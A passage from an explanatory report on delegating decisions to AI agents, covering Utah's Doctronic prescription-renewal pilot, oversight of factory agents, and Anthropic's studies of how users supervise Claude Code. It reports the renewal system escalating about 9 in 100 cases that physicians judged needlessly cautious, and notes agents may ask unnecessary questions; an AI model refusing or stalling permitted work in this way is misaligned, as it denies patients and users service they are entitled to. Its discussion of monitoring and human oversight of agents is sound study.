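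A more basic limit is that the physicians judged renewals on the information the system had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis of kidney disease, the system and both physicians could agree on a renewal that her own doctor would have refused. High agreement shows that the system reaches much the same conclusions as physicians from the same facts, but it doesn't show that the system collected the right facts.

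The state gave percentages without case counts, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. In *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the state's medical board, Utah officials reported that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but agreement doesn't show that the decisions were correct.

The escalations matter too, because they determine how much work delegation saves. About 9 in 100 cases went to a physician who thought the system had been too cautious. The state's data sheet, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), calls this overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, a physician and co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more, a choice that would partly decide which patients see a doctor. Approving more would save physicians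 time, but unless the system can tell unnecessary escalations from necessary ones, it would also approve some of the 19 cases per 100 that physicians agreed needed more information.

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate" in any case where its system and the physicians disagreed. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the Office judged that the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The Office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet. It had only anecdotes about service in several languages and at all hours, and had left most measures of benefit for later phases. Nobody has therefore shown that the pilot improves adherence,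 one of the main reasons for starting it.

Seven months into the partnership, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, said there were still "doctors in the loop, but the AI is still doing all the work". So although the state announced the system as "autonomous", those five months of results show how it performs when physicians authorise each case and can still stop it.

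The evaluation has become more independent. According to Stanford Law School's March 2026 summary, Utah had no plans for independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's own findings. The state published its first results two months later and has since started an outside evaluation.

### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which regulates the state's physicians, recommended suspending the pilot immediately. It complained that the state had told it about the agreement only once the system was live. Its main argument was that each refill requires someone to reassess the patient, adjust doses safely and look for side effects and new interactions, and that without this, patients may stay on outdated or poor treatment for months or years.

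The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that a physician still approved every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the Office could change or cancel it. They also invited the Board to review the data and comment on future proposals.

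The Board feared that an AI system would renew prescriptions without a clinician's judgement. The state replied that a clinician was still judging every case, but this is true only in phase one. Once the pilot enters phase two, the state will need evidence that the system does the reassessment well enough by itself.

The Board's description of a refill is also an ideal. If covering clinicians often approve renewals from a queue, as the Office suggests in its memorandum, many patients don't get a thorough reassessment now. A fair test would compare the system with current practice in Utah's clinics, including how often physicians notice that a patient should stop taking a drug. Measuring how often the system agrees with Doctronic's physicians does not provide that comparison.

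The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists, related specialists and medical students, wrote to the Board in June to urge strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. By then the state and the Board had set up a joint working group. The Board now sees proposals before approval but can only advise on them.

### What the system cannot see

Critics of the pilot also argued that Doctronic's system has too little information about its patients. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not her test results, her doctor's notes or why a hospital told her to stop taking a drug. A patient who takes the antidepressant sertraline might have been diagnosed with bipolar disorder since her last prescription, which would matter a great deal in deciding whether to renew it. The system may never receive that information if she does not mention it.

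In its May memorandum, the Office chose to require Doctronic to recommend that a patient either let it obtain her electronic health record or speak to a physician by video, and to record the reason if she declined. It had also considered making one of these steps mandatory, or leaving the pilot as it was. It argued that a strict requirement would shut out people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate and may have the most to gain from the service. It also pointed out that pharmacists and telehealth companies already renew prescriptions without full records.

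The memorandum contains a strong argument against its own recommendation. Emergency physicians can examine a patient who has no records, and a local pharmacist may remember her. Doctronic's system has neither advantage, and it handles long-term illness, where the Office concedes that missing records matter most. The Office thought the remaining risk was modest partly because physicians were reviewing every renewal. As with the reply to the Board, that reason no longer applies once phase one ends.

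The option also lets the patient decline to share her records and still get her tablets. This respects her control over her own data, but she then decides how much information the system has when it checks whether her drug is still safe, and she may not know which facts matter.

### Whose name is on the prescription

Every AI-generated renewal carries the name of a licensed physician employed by the company. In phase one, a physician has approved each case, but in later phases the physician named on the prescription may never have seen the case.

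Under the agreement, the Division will not enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a provider who relies on Doctronic's system "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. A physician in that position would not have made the prescribing decision and would not face the usual professional sanctions for it under those rules. In the FAQ, however, the Office says that the named professionals are responsible for what the tool does and that the licensing standards that apply to them are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the signed agreement.

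The waiver covers only enforcement by the state's licensing authority. Patients can still sue, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the Office and the Division that arise from the pilot. But in its terms of service, Doctronic claimed that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that any doctor–patient relationship existed, and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Although $200 is far more than the $4 that a renewal costs, according to Becker's Hospital Review, it would be almost nothing as compensation for a stroke.

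In May the Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause. For renewals, it also proposed removing the denial of a doctor–patient relationship and lifting the cap on claims. It reasoned that Doctronic was in practice exercising the kind of clinical judgement for which physicians face malpractice claims. The Office now says that companies in its programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

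The signed agreement contains no insurance clause, but Becker's reported in January that Doctronic had taken out malpractice cover holding its system to the same standard as a physician. The Office now requires companies either to insure against harm from AI or to self-insure. Nobody yet knows how a court would apply such a policy. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford who is also on the state's advisory group, said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not worked out who is liable, mostly because they have not been asked to.

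### From renewals to diagnosis

Mello considers most of the drugs in the pilot low-risk. She worries more about scope creep, in which approving one limited use of AI quickly leads to a much larger role than anyone first intended.

Utah has already approved Legion Health, which renews some psychiatric drugs, and August AI for further renewal pilots. It has also authorised Nolla Health's system to diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it. A renewal agent continues a treatment that a physician chose, whereas the acne system chooses the treatment itself, so its limits are tighter. Two physicians must approve every prescription at first, and the system may not treat minors, pregnant patients or severe cases. According to the state's slides, about 40 new proposals are awaiting evaluation.

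Scope can also grow within a pilot. Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes, once Doctronic's system has proved safe. Under the agreement, the Office's director can amend the company's plan in writing after consulting the Division. Such a change would increase the number of decisions that physicians no longer make one by one, even though their job titles and the steps in the renewal process would stay the same.

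## Setting limits in advance in factory work

Factories have let machines act without a person approving each action for decades, while Utah's regulators are arguing about whether software may do the same. A welding robot may make thousands of welds in a shift without anyone authorising them individually, because engineers decided beforehand how it should move and when it must stop. AI agents extend this arrangement to decisions that engineers cannot specify as exactly, such as which order to make first after a machine breaks down.

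### The layers of factory control

Engineers usually describe factory control as a stack of layers. The lower layers act faster and leave people less to decide while the line is running.

Safety functions are the bottom layer. Many stamping presses, for example, have a light curtain, a row of light beams in front of the tool. If a hand breaks a beam, the press stops within a fraction of a second, however urgent the order. Zhang (2026) points out in *Agent Manufacturing* that the engineering standards for such functions assume control logic that engineers can analyse exhaustively. Nobody can analyse a language model that way, so agents are poorly suited to this layer.

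A programmable logic controller runs the press cycle, feeding the sheet, closing the tool and ejecting the part. People write the program and choose settings such as the pressing force in advance, but they decide nothing during a stroke.

People first make real-time decisions at the third layer, operator monitoring. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems collect readings from the controllers and show them on a screen. An operator who sees the force gradually rising can slow the press, change a setting or call maintenance. She is on the loop because the press keeps running if she does nothing.

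At the fourth layer, a manufacturing execution system turns the production plan into jobs for particular machines and records what each machine made. Supervisors make decisions here over minutes and hours, such as which job to move when a press fails. At the top layer, enterprise resource planning (ERP) software holds the orders, stock and costs, which planners use to decide what to make and buy over the coming days and weeks.

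Agents are being introduced mainly in the top two layers and in the maintenance work alongside them, partly because a controller must respond within a fixed cycle and, as Zhang notes, an agent's response time is hard to bound. An agent can still affect a machine indirectly by changing a setting that the controller follows. But agents are most likely to take over decisions from planners, supervisors and maintenance engineers, because people already make few decisions in the lower layers.

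### The work of coordination

Zhang argues that every earlier wave of industrial automation left people to coordinate production, and that agents are the first technology suited to taking over this work. Zhang divides the coordination into five kinds of thinking and illustrates them with a customer's order for a plastic medical device housing, due in eleven weeks.

Interpreting means turning the request into something the plant can make. For example, a design agent warns that one wall may sink as the plastic cools and offers two other shapes, and an engineer picks one. Allocating means assigning the job to machines and times. Negotiating means settling conflicts, such as when the best press is already taken and the agents split a job between two machines. Diagnosing means finding the cause of a problem. When a dimension starts to drift, a quality agent flags the mould temperature as a possible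 cause, because somebody serviced the chiller the week before, and sends maintenance a request to check. Governing means setting the goals, deciding how far to trust the agents and auditing the results. Zhang thinks people should keep doing the governing even if software could do it, because somebody has to be accountable.

No factory works like this yet. Zhang calls the example a near-future composite and considers the design step the most mature part.

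Coordination errors can be expensive even when every machine stays within its safe range, and light curtains and emergency stops don't protect a company from them. *Five Steps Every Manufacturer and Supply Chain Manager Should Take*, in the National Law Review, describes a hypothetical car-parts supplier whose forecasting agent cuts its steel orders because of a faulty demand signal. The supplier then faces rushed freight, a penalty for late delivery and a dispute over minimum volumes.

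### Working within the rules and changing them

Software agents were allocating factory work long before language models existed. In one common method, the contract net, an agent announces a job, agents representing the machines bid for it, and the best bid wins. The designer fixes the possible messages, the bidding rules and the objective, and each agent decides only whether to bid and what to bid, which Zhang calls thin autonomy.

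An agent with thick autonomy can change the protocol while the protocol is running. If no press bids for an urgent job, a thin agent can only report the failure, but a thick agent might suggest making half the parts now and asking the customer to take the rest later, even though its designers defined no message for this. Zhang uses the term "Agent Manufacturing" for factories that coordinate work mainly through the reasoning of thick agents. The term does not cover a chat window that translates requests into commands from a fixed list.

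The difference matters for control because designers can't work out beforehand every type of move an agent with thick autonomy might make. They could do this for the older systems, which they made safe largely by restricting the protocol.

However, the distinction is less sharp in practice, because an agent can think of actions it isn't permitted to take. If the agent in the stamping plant can only place bids and send messages to the planner, it may think of splitting the order, but the planner still decides. If the same agent also has access to customers' delivery dates, it can rearrange the order itself. To the planner, the agent's freedom to act without her matters more than its inventiveness. Researchers are trying hybrid designs in which a language model reasons above a conventional, certifiable execution layer, although Zhang says nobody has settled where to draw the line between the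 two.

Zhang's account of coordination as purely human before language models also needs qualifying, because Zhang accepts that contract-net systems were already allocating jobs. The central claim is a forecast. Zhang argues that agents are the right type of technology to take over coordination, but does not claim that they have done so.

### What researchers have built

The most systematic evidence comes from *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026). Foundation models are large general-purpose models, including language models. In September 2025 the researchers searched four databases and found 2,341 unique records. They kept 88 publications that described an actual application, implementation or case study in which such a model helped to choose actions. Eighty of these dated from 2024 or 2025.

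They rated each system on the nine-level technology readiness scale, which runs from basic principles to operational use. Fourteen systems (15.9%) were at the research stage, levels 1 to 3. Sixty-six (75.0%) were in development, levels 4 to 6, which covers laboratory validation and demonstrations. Only eight (9.1%) reached levels 7 to 9. Those levels include system prototypes, so at most eight systems could have been in routine operation. Some of those eight may not have been in factories, because only 19 of the 88 publications dealt with production and manufacturing control. The largest group, with 34 publications, covered areas such as power grids, cloud computing and transport.

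The researchers also recorded each system's purpose and compared the results with an earlier review of conventional industrial agents. A publication could count under several purposes.

| Purpose | Publications (of 88) | Share of all purposes recorded | Share in the earlier review |
|---|---|---|---|
| User assistance | 71 | 30.9% | 0% |
| Process optimisation | 37 | 16.1% | 3.4% |
| Monitoring | 36 | 15.7% | 8.5% |
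| Diagnosis and fault management | 24 | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| Control | 23 | 10.0% | 15.3% |
| Planning | 15 | 6.5% | 35.6% |
| Scheduling | 11 | 4.8% | 15.3% |
| Dispatching | 10 | 4.3% | 13.6% |

Planning's share fell partly because user assistance, a new category, takes up almost a third of the total. Even without that category, planning would make up only about 9% of purposes. Only three of the 88 publications (about 3%) gave evidence of negotiation, compared with about 42% in the earlier review.

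This fits poorly with Zhang's thesis, because allocating and negotiating are central to coordination and the new agents were rarest in those tasks. They were more common in diagnosis, probably because language models are good at reading maintenance logs and operators' reports. Most of the systems helped people coordinate production rather than taking over the job.

The survey may understate or overstate the progress of agents in manufacturing. Agents have improved a great deal since the search closed, and Henkel and colleagues warn that companies may not disclose systems that work. But many of the published systems had been tested only in simulations or at a single site, and unstable or invented output was among the most common complaints. The 9.1% is a share of publications, so it doesn't show how many factories use agents.

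### How many plants use agents

The best available figures on manufacturers' use of agentic AI are old and come from the United States. In early 2025, the Manufacturing Leadership Council, part of the National Association of Manufacturers, found that 6% of the manufacturers it surveyed were using agentic AI and 24% expected to within two years. The 24% is still a forecast, although the two years are almost over. Henderson, Chavali and Berckman (2025) report these figures in *Agentic AI*. All three work for Deloitte, which advises companies on adopting AI.

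Much higher figures for "AI in manufacturing" mostly concern technology other than AI agents. In the Manufacturing Leadership Council's *Survey* (2026), 76% of respondents used vision systems and 66% used machine learning, neither of which needs an agent. Expectations were also well ahead of practice. Some 79% agreed at least partly that factories will become self-managing and self-learning, though most of them agreed only partly. Only 28% considered their own plants even somewhat smart today.

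Managers are cautious about handing whole processes over to AI agents. In a 2026 survey by the consulting firm PwC, cited by the National Law Review, 37% of operations leaders were comfortable with agents running a process from end to end. The share who have let agents do so could be much lower.

In Europe, reported deployments range from giving advice to rearranging people's shifts. Rotomate, a Finnish start-up whose customers include the forestry company Metsä Group and the steelmaker SSAB, sells agents that diagnose machine faults and write maintenance instructions. Conventional vibration analysis supplies the measurements, and a person always confirms the decision, according to etn.fi's *Seuraava askel ennakoivassa kunnossapidossa on tekoälyinsinööri*. Later versions may order spare parts and create work orders. Rotomate's chief executive says that letting the system start physical maintenance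 is not a short-term goal because of safety and responsibility.

Norbert Jung, who heads Bosch's factory-software business, describes agents with more authority. In *Factory 2030 runs on more than code*, Jung (2025) writes that a scheduling agent can reshuffle shifts, reassign workers and notify them in real time. He says people stay "on the loop" and that successful agents defer when their confidence is low. But a supervisor's power to intervene gives little agency to the worker whose shift the agent has just moved. Jung also says one agent saves about €1 million per plant a year, but he gives no supporting data, and his company has an interest in selling such systems.

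Researchers at Örebro University in Sweden let software agents manage scheduling, maintenance and energy use, and tried changes first on a digital twin, a virtual copy of the equipment. Production time in robotic assembly cells fell by about 24% and energy use by 28%, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *AI-system kan göra industrin mer effektiv och hållbar*. The researchers still have to test the system on a larger scale.

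The American examples come largely from suppliers too. Zhang cites a Siemens project at PepsiCo in which agents proposed changes to facilities and simulations were used to check them. This reportedly raised throughput by 20% and cut capital spending by 10–15%. This use of agents is promising, partly because a bad layout in a simulation harms nobody, but it does not show that agents can run the finished plant.

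China has an official target of 1,000 industrial agents by 2027, along with 500 demonstration projects, according to Zhang. The target doesn't show how many agents are already working, and recent Chinese reports mostly cover preparation and demonstrations. China Daily's *AI integration fuels manufacturing upgrade* (2026) describes a wheeled humanoid robot that picked items from crowded bins without human help at a Shanghai fair in October 2026. CGTN's *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026) reports that a Beijing conference in December held a forum on testing the reliability of industrial agents and getting them to work together.

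### Inspecting a part and choosing a site

Factory decisions differ too much for one degree of delegation to suit them all. Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, propose a "mixed agency" model for choosing how much to delegate. They break every action into a trigger, a decision and its execution, with optional checks after the decision and after the execution. An "orchestrator", which can be a person or an AI system, then assigns the work to people, AI or both.

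The choice depends partly on what knowledge is available in a form the AI can use: past data, facts about the company, predictions, procedures, and rules about what is allowed. It also depends on whether the problem is routine, how serious a mistake would be, how clear the goal is and how many solutions are possible.

Marx and colleagues' first case is the visual inspection of painted car parts, in which a system judges the paint and then passes or rejects the part. They let the AI handle the whole process because the company has thousands of labelled examples, the task is routine, there are only two possible answers, and mistakes have mild consequences. When a new type of part appears, the AI still decides and sorts, but a person checks its work, and the corrections help retrain it.

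Factories already delegate decisions like this without language-model agents. The Latvian garden-furniture maker EKJU uses lasers and an AI model to find resin pockets in boards, according to lasi.lv's *Latvijā izstrādāts MI risinājums palīdz samazināt koksnes zudumus*. The system grades each board A, B or C and sends it to one of three production lines within seconds. Workers used to open every pack and examine the boards by hand, and the company still wrote off timber worth €300,000 to €400,000 in some years. EKJU's specialists taught the developers what resin pockets look like, so the workers' knowledge still shapes the grading even though they no longer grade each board.

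Some inspection errors are much more serious than others, though. Accepting a cracked brake disc could kill someone, while a scratched door panel may only annoy a customer. The two tasks may otherwise look alike, and Marx and colleagues give no rule for weighing a severe consequence against the fact that a task is routine and has a clear goal.

Their second case is choosing where to build a factory after a geopolitical change. The decision is rare and hard to reverse, there are many possible sites, and the relevant knowledge is scattered across tax rules, logistics models and political forecasts. For this decision, they recommend that managers and the AI share the work. If the company has written down its criteria, the AI can screen locations and challenge the managers' reasoning, while the managers make the final choice.

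Marx and colleagues consider full delegation unlikely because AI's logical reasoning is weak and dealing with the people affected requires social judgement. The first reason weakens as models improve, but the second may last longer, since a local government will probably want to negotiate with someone who can make commitments for the company.

Sharing the work with an AI also doesn't guarantee that managers keep most of the control over a decision. If the AI reduces 200 possible sites to five, the person who wrote the screening criteria has ruled out 195 before the managers choose. To keep that control, the managers would need to examine the criteria and some of the rejected sites.

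Marx and colleagues illustrate the model with both problems, which they observed in manufacturing companies, but they did not test whether following the model leads to better decisions.

### Oversight before the agent acts

Baum and colleagues propose setting an agent's operating limits beforehand and revising them afterwards, an approach they call anticipatory oversight. It fits factories well.

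Suppose an agent adjusts the mould temperature on a line that makes plastic housings. Baum and colleagues would have its supervisor specify four things. The first is its purpose, such as keeping the housings within tolerance and putting quality before speed. The second is what it may do, such as setting the temperature between 60 and 70°C but not changing the pressure. The third is what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, such as a hospital waiting for the batch. The fourth is when it must escalate, perhaps if two sensors disagree or the plant switches to an unfamiliar plastic.

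A written limit has no effect unless something enforces it. Developers can train an agent to respect its limits, build checks into the way it selects actions, or restrict it from outside. Factories are well suited to outside restrictions because a controller can reject any value above 70°C, however the agent reached it.

Baum and colleagues argue that this is still human oversight, even if nobody is watching when the temperature changes, because people still influence what the agent does while it is in use. If the engineer narrows the range to 62–68°C, the agent behaves differently. She also examines its record, corrects the limits and decides whether it should run at all. Managers oversee employees in much the same way, by setting goals and reviewing results without approving every step.

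The argument holds only if she actually does these things. Baum and colleagues warn that documented limits and scheduled reviews can become a formality, with the paperwork complete but nobody reading the records. They also think that current agents generally don't meet the conditions for this kind of oversight, which include reliably following the limits and leaving a record that people can check against those limits. Where effective oversight of a high-risk system requires those conditions, they advise postponing its use until it meets them.

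Baum and colleagues limit their account to one person supervising one or more agents, but in a factory, a process engineer, a production planner and a safety officer may all set limits for the same production line. The planner may want wide limits to keep production moving, while the safety officer may want narrow ones. Anticipatory oversight keeps some human in control, though that may not be the person working at the machine.

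### The situation nobody foresaw

Baum and colleagues agree that nobody can foresee every situation, but they argue that the limits don't have to be complete. People write down what they can, the agent escalates unfamiliar cases, and reviews reveal what the limits left out. This approach is reasonable if something detects that a case is unfamiliar and the damage before the next review is tolerable.

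A trial at the Swedish research institute RISE shows how the first condition can fail. AI agents monitored a simulated timber-drying kiln and could diagnose faults and request actions within preset limits. When a humidity sensor gradually began to give false readings, none of the AI models identified the fault, and the simulated timber was damaged without any alarm, according to etn.se's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn*.

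Limits on an agent's actions are little help when a sensor gives a false reading. If the humidity reading is too high, the agent can stay within its limits and still dry the timber too much. An escalation rule based on the agent's confidence won't help either if the agent is confident in the false reading. The kiln needs a check that doesn't depend on the same sensor, such as a second sensor or regular weighing of the timber.

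Sensor drift is a familiar fault, so engineers could have foreseen it. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that agents miss ordinary problems than that people cannot anticipate unusual ones. It also does not show that a human operator would have noticed the drift in time.

RISE is working on giving agents more context, including what each sensor measures, where it is and which values are reasonable. According to etn.se, 50 degrees may be normal in a timber kiln but a serious fault in a cooling system. Such context should help an agent recognise absurd readings, but it may help less with slow drift, because a false reading can stay within the reasonable range for a long time.

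The second condition depends on the process. If a scheduling agent keeps putting small orders last, a weekly review may catch the pattern before it does much harm. In a chemical plant, one error can spread quickly through connected equipment. A weekly review would come too late, so the plant would have to give the agent much narrower limits or no authority to act.

### From recommending a setting to changing it

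In April 2026 the American software company Sight Machine (2026) previewed groups of agents that pursue goals such as higher output or fewer defects. The agents first analyse production and recommend settings to operators. The company says that as the agents prove reliable, a manufacturer can let them control particular settings directly.

On the housing line, the agent might at first recommend that the operator lower the mould temperature from 68 to 65°C. She looks at the latest parts, agrees and enters the new value. Later, the plant could let the agent prepare the change and wait for her to confirm it. In a third arrangement, the agent sends the new value to the controller itself, and she sees it on her screen. The agent's reasoning may be the same in all three, but in the third the change goes ahead if she does nothing.

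Sight Machine's announcement gives no results and no standard for deciding when an agent is reliable enough. An agent's good record as an adviser is weaker evidence than it seems. If one recommendation in ten is bad and the operator rejects it, the line's good results reflect her judgement as well as the agent's. The Utah pilot's first results have the same limitation. A plant could get better evidence by recording the rejected recommendations and testing them on a digital twin before it stops requiring the operator's approval.

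Connecting an agent to machine controls is already technically possible. Liu, Xu and Polzer (2026), in *Agentic AI-enabled Semantic Commissioning of a Cognitive Digital Twin for Reconfigurable Manufacturing*, built a laboratory cell with two industrial robots and two conveyors. Their agent can change machine settings, such as a robot's feed rate, and start safety sequences. It asks a person for help when it is unsure what its camera shows. The researchers measured how well the system recognised equipment and how quickly it built the digital twin, which took two hours on average instead of several weeks. They did not report whether the agent chose good feed rates, so the experiment is little help in deciding how much authority to give it.

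Before letting an agent control the mould temperature, the process engineer would need to decide how far and how often the agent may change it, what the machine should do if the agent stops responding, and whether the operator can take back control without asking anyone. The operator no longer chooses the temperature but has to notice when the agent has chosen badly, which is harder if she rarely sets it herself.

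Limits become harder to write with each setting that agents control. A mould temperature of 69°C and a low pressure may each be acceptable alone but produce warped housings together. If one agent optimises output and another optimises quality, each could stay within its own limits while their combined changes ruin a batch. Zhang lists this among the new ways such factories could fail. The engineer therefore also has to set limits on combinations of settings, and test them again whenever the plant gives an agent control of another setting.

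## Approving each step or stepping in when needed in knowledge work

Professionals can often supervise an agent while it works, because much of what they produce is a draft until somebody sends, signs or releases it. If a consultant stops an agent halfway through a report, she may lose an hour, whereas stopping a chemical process halfway can ruin a batch. The consultant can therefore approve every step, let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong, or read only the finished report.

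### Supervising a long task

Suppose a supermarket company is thinking of buying a family firm with twelve bakeries. A consultant gives an agent the firm's accounts and some market data, and asks for a report on whether the firm is worth its price.

The consultant starts by setting the goal. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) compares how people describe long tasks to humans and to AI systems. It found that people focused on high-level goals when instructing humans, but gave AI detailed paths to follow and rules about when to check in. The consultant might ask a junior colleague only to find out what the bakeries are worth, but tell the agent which years to compare and to ask before it leaves out a bakery. She would have left those decisions to the colleague.

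She also decides how much to approve. With step approval, she authorises very small actions case by case. The agent proposes an action, such as opening a folder or running a calculation, and waits for her. With auto-approval, the agent acts without waiting, under a standing delegation. She is on the loop while she watches, but if she goes into a meeting, nobody supervises the agent until she returns.

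She can interrupt the agent while it works, for example to tell it that one bakery closed in March. The agent can also stop to ask her a question, such as whether to value the buildings separately. Her answer may affect the report more than approving fifty file openings would. At the end she reviews the report and accepts it, corrects it or sends the agent back to work.

### How supervision changes with experience

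Much of the evidence on these choices comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. The study defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents.

The researchers used two sets of data from late 2025 and early 2026. One came from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and let them follow whole sessions. The other was a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. The API data cover thousands of customers, but the researchers could not group the calls into sessions.

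By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full auto-approval in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

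Anthropic explains the two trends as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the company also notes that its default settings push beginners towards approval, and that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who distrust the agent may also stop using it long before their 750th session, so the figures don't show how much any one person's habits change.

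Most turns leave little time to interrupt. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough for a developer to watch easily. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Few developers will watch the agent throughout a 45-minute turn.

Users interrupt Claude for several reasons, not only to correct it. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrected something. In 17%, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. In 7%, the user wanted to take the next step themselves.

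Claude Code also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of these stops). Another 13% were to clarify a vague request, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation.

Such questions can let users make decisions they would not otherwise have known about. But the agent determines which decisions reach the user, and Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

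### Less agency or a different kind

A user who auto-approves everything no longer authorises each action but can still change or stop the work. In some ways she gains influence. Step approval mostly lets her accept or reject the next action, whereas interrupting lets her change the goal. She can also focus on the direction of the work instead of on requests to open files.

Intervening less often need not worsen the results. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and employees of an AI company are probably unusually good at directing its agent.

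The user loses the assurance that the agent will wait for her. She can interrupt only if she notices a problem, and by then the agent may have acted. If users interrupt 9% of turns independently, a session of four turns has about a 69% chance of containing no interruption. The figures don't show whether the user in such a session was watching and satisfied or was answering email. Similarly, when the physician signs every renewal, the signatures don't show whether she reviewed each one.

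Mitchell and colleagues argue that current products make agents harder to monitor than they should be. Interfaces display instructions to audit and double-check an agent's work, but the mechanisms users need to do so effectively are "virtually absent". In their view, users bear almost all the responsibility for oversight.

For experienced developers, moving to auto-approval looks more like a different kind of agency than a loss of it, because they can test code before releasing it and can usually undo a bad change. This is harder to conclude about law or finance. As Anthropic notes, checking an agent's output in those fields may take significant effort, so people may adopt this style of supervision more slowly.

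Anthropic also advises governments against requiring people to approve every action, arguing that this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. The company has a commercial interest in agents that stop less often, but the argument is sound for minor actions. It does not apply to requiring approval only for particular actions, such as paying an invoice or filing a document with a court.

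People seem to want something similar. In the study *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants often described having AI do large parts of a task while they kept authority at important decision points. Wanting more collaboration with the AI was not associated with wanting more or less automation, so a person's wish to stay involved is a poor guide to how much of the work they want to do themselves.

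### Complex tasks and irreversible actions

People were less involved in more complex tasks. In the API sample, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each action becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who give the agent more independence, may bring more of the complex tasks.

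Both percentages are probably too high. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes detected involvement where there was none. The study also reports that 73% of all tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way", a much looser test than requiring a person to act before the action takes effect. However, a customer's employees may have reviewed some of the work later, out of the researchers' view.

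Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is reassuring about individual actions, but the share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be much higher. For example, an agent might make 99 tool calls to look up an order and draft a reply, and then send the reply. Only 1% of its actions would be irreversible, but every task of this kind would include one.

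The sample also gives extra weight to jobs with many tool calls. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, while business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and online retail each made up no more than a few per cent. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests, and all the data came from one company's models.

### Who makes the decisions

Approvals and interruptions show when people act, but not which decisions they make. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined these decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions involving about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

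An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and what code to write. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

A user can therefore auto-approve every action and still decide most of what the agent builds. However, Claude made about 30% of the planning decisions, and these can include the decision that the work is good enough. The percentages also don't show which decisions mattered most. For example, choosing a design for a payroll system may affect its users more than twenty decisions about which file to use.

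The classifier also rated each user's expertise at the specific task, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. An accountant who has never written Python could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce and caught the case it mishandled.

| Measure | Novices | More expert users |
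|---|---|---|
| Claude's actions per prompt | About 5 | About 12 (experts) |
| Words of output per prompt | About 600 | About 3,200 (experts) |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success in sessions that hit trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Abandoned sessions among those that hit trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

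Verified success required hard evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the subject brought most of the benefit.

Experts gave Claude more work per instruction and still got better results. This suggests that users can delegate more without losing control if they know what to ask for and what to check. The evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests, though, because the ratings of expertise and success came from the same transcripts. A user may look more expert simply because the session went smoothly and Claude had no reason to correct her. The researchers compared sessions with similar work, value and subject matter, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

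Training in programming mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. This shows that lawyers and accountants can direct an agent to write software, but it doesn't show that they can safely delegate legal advice or an audit.

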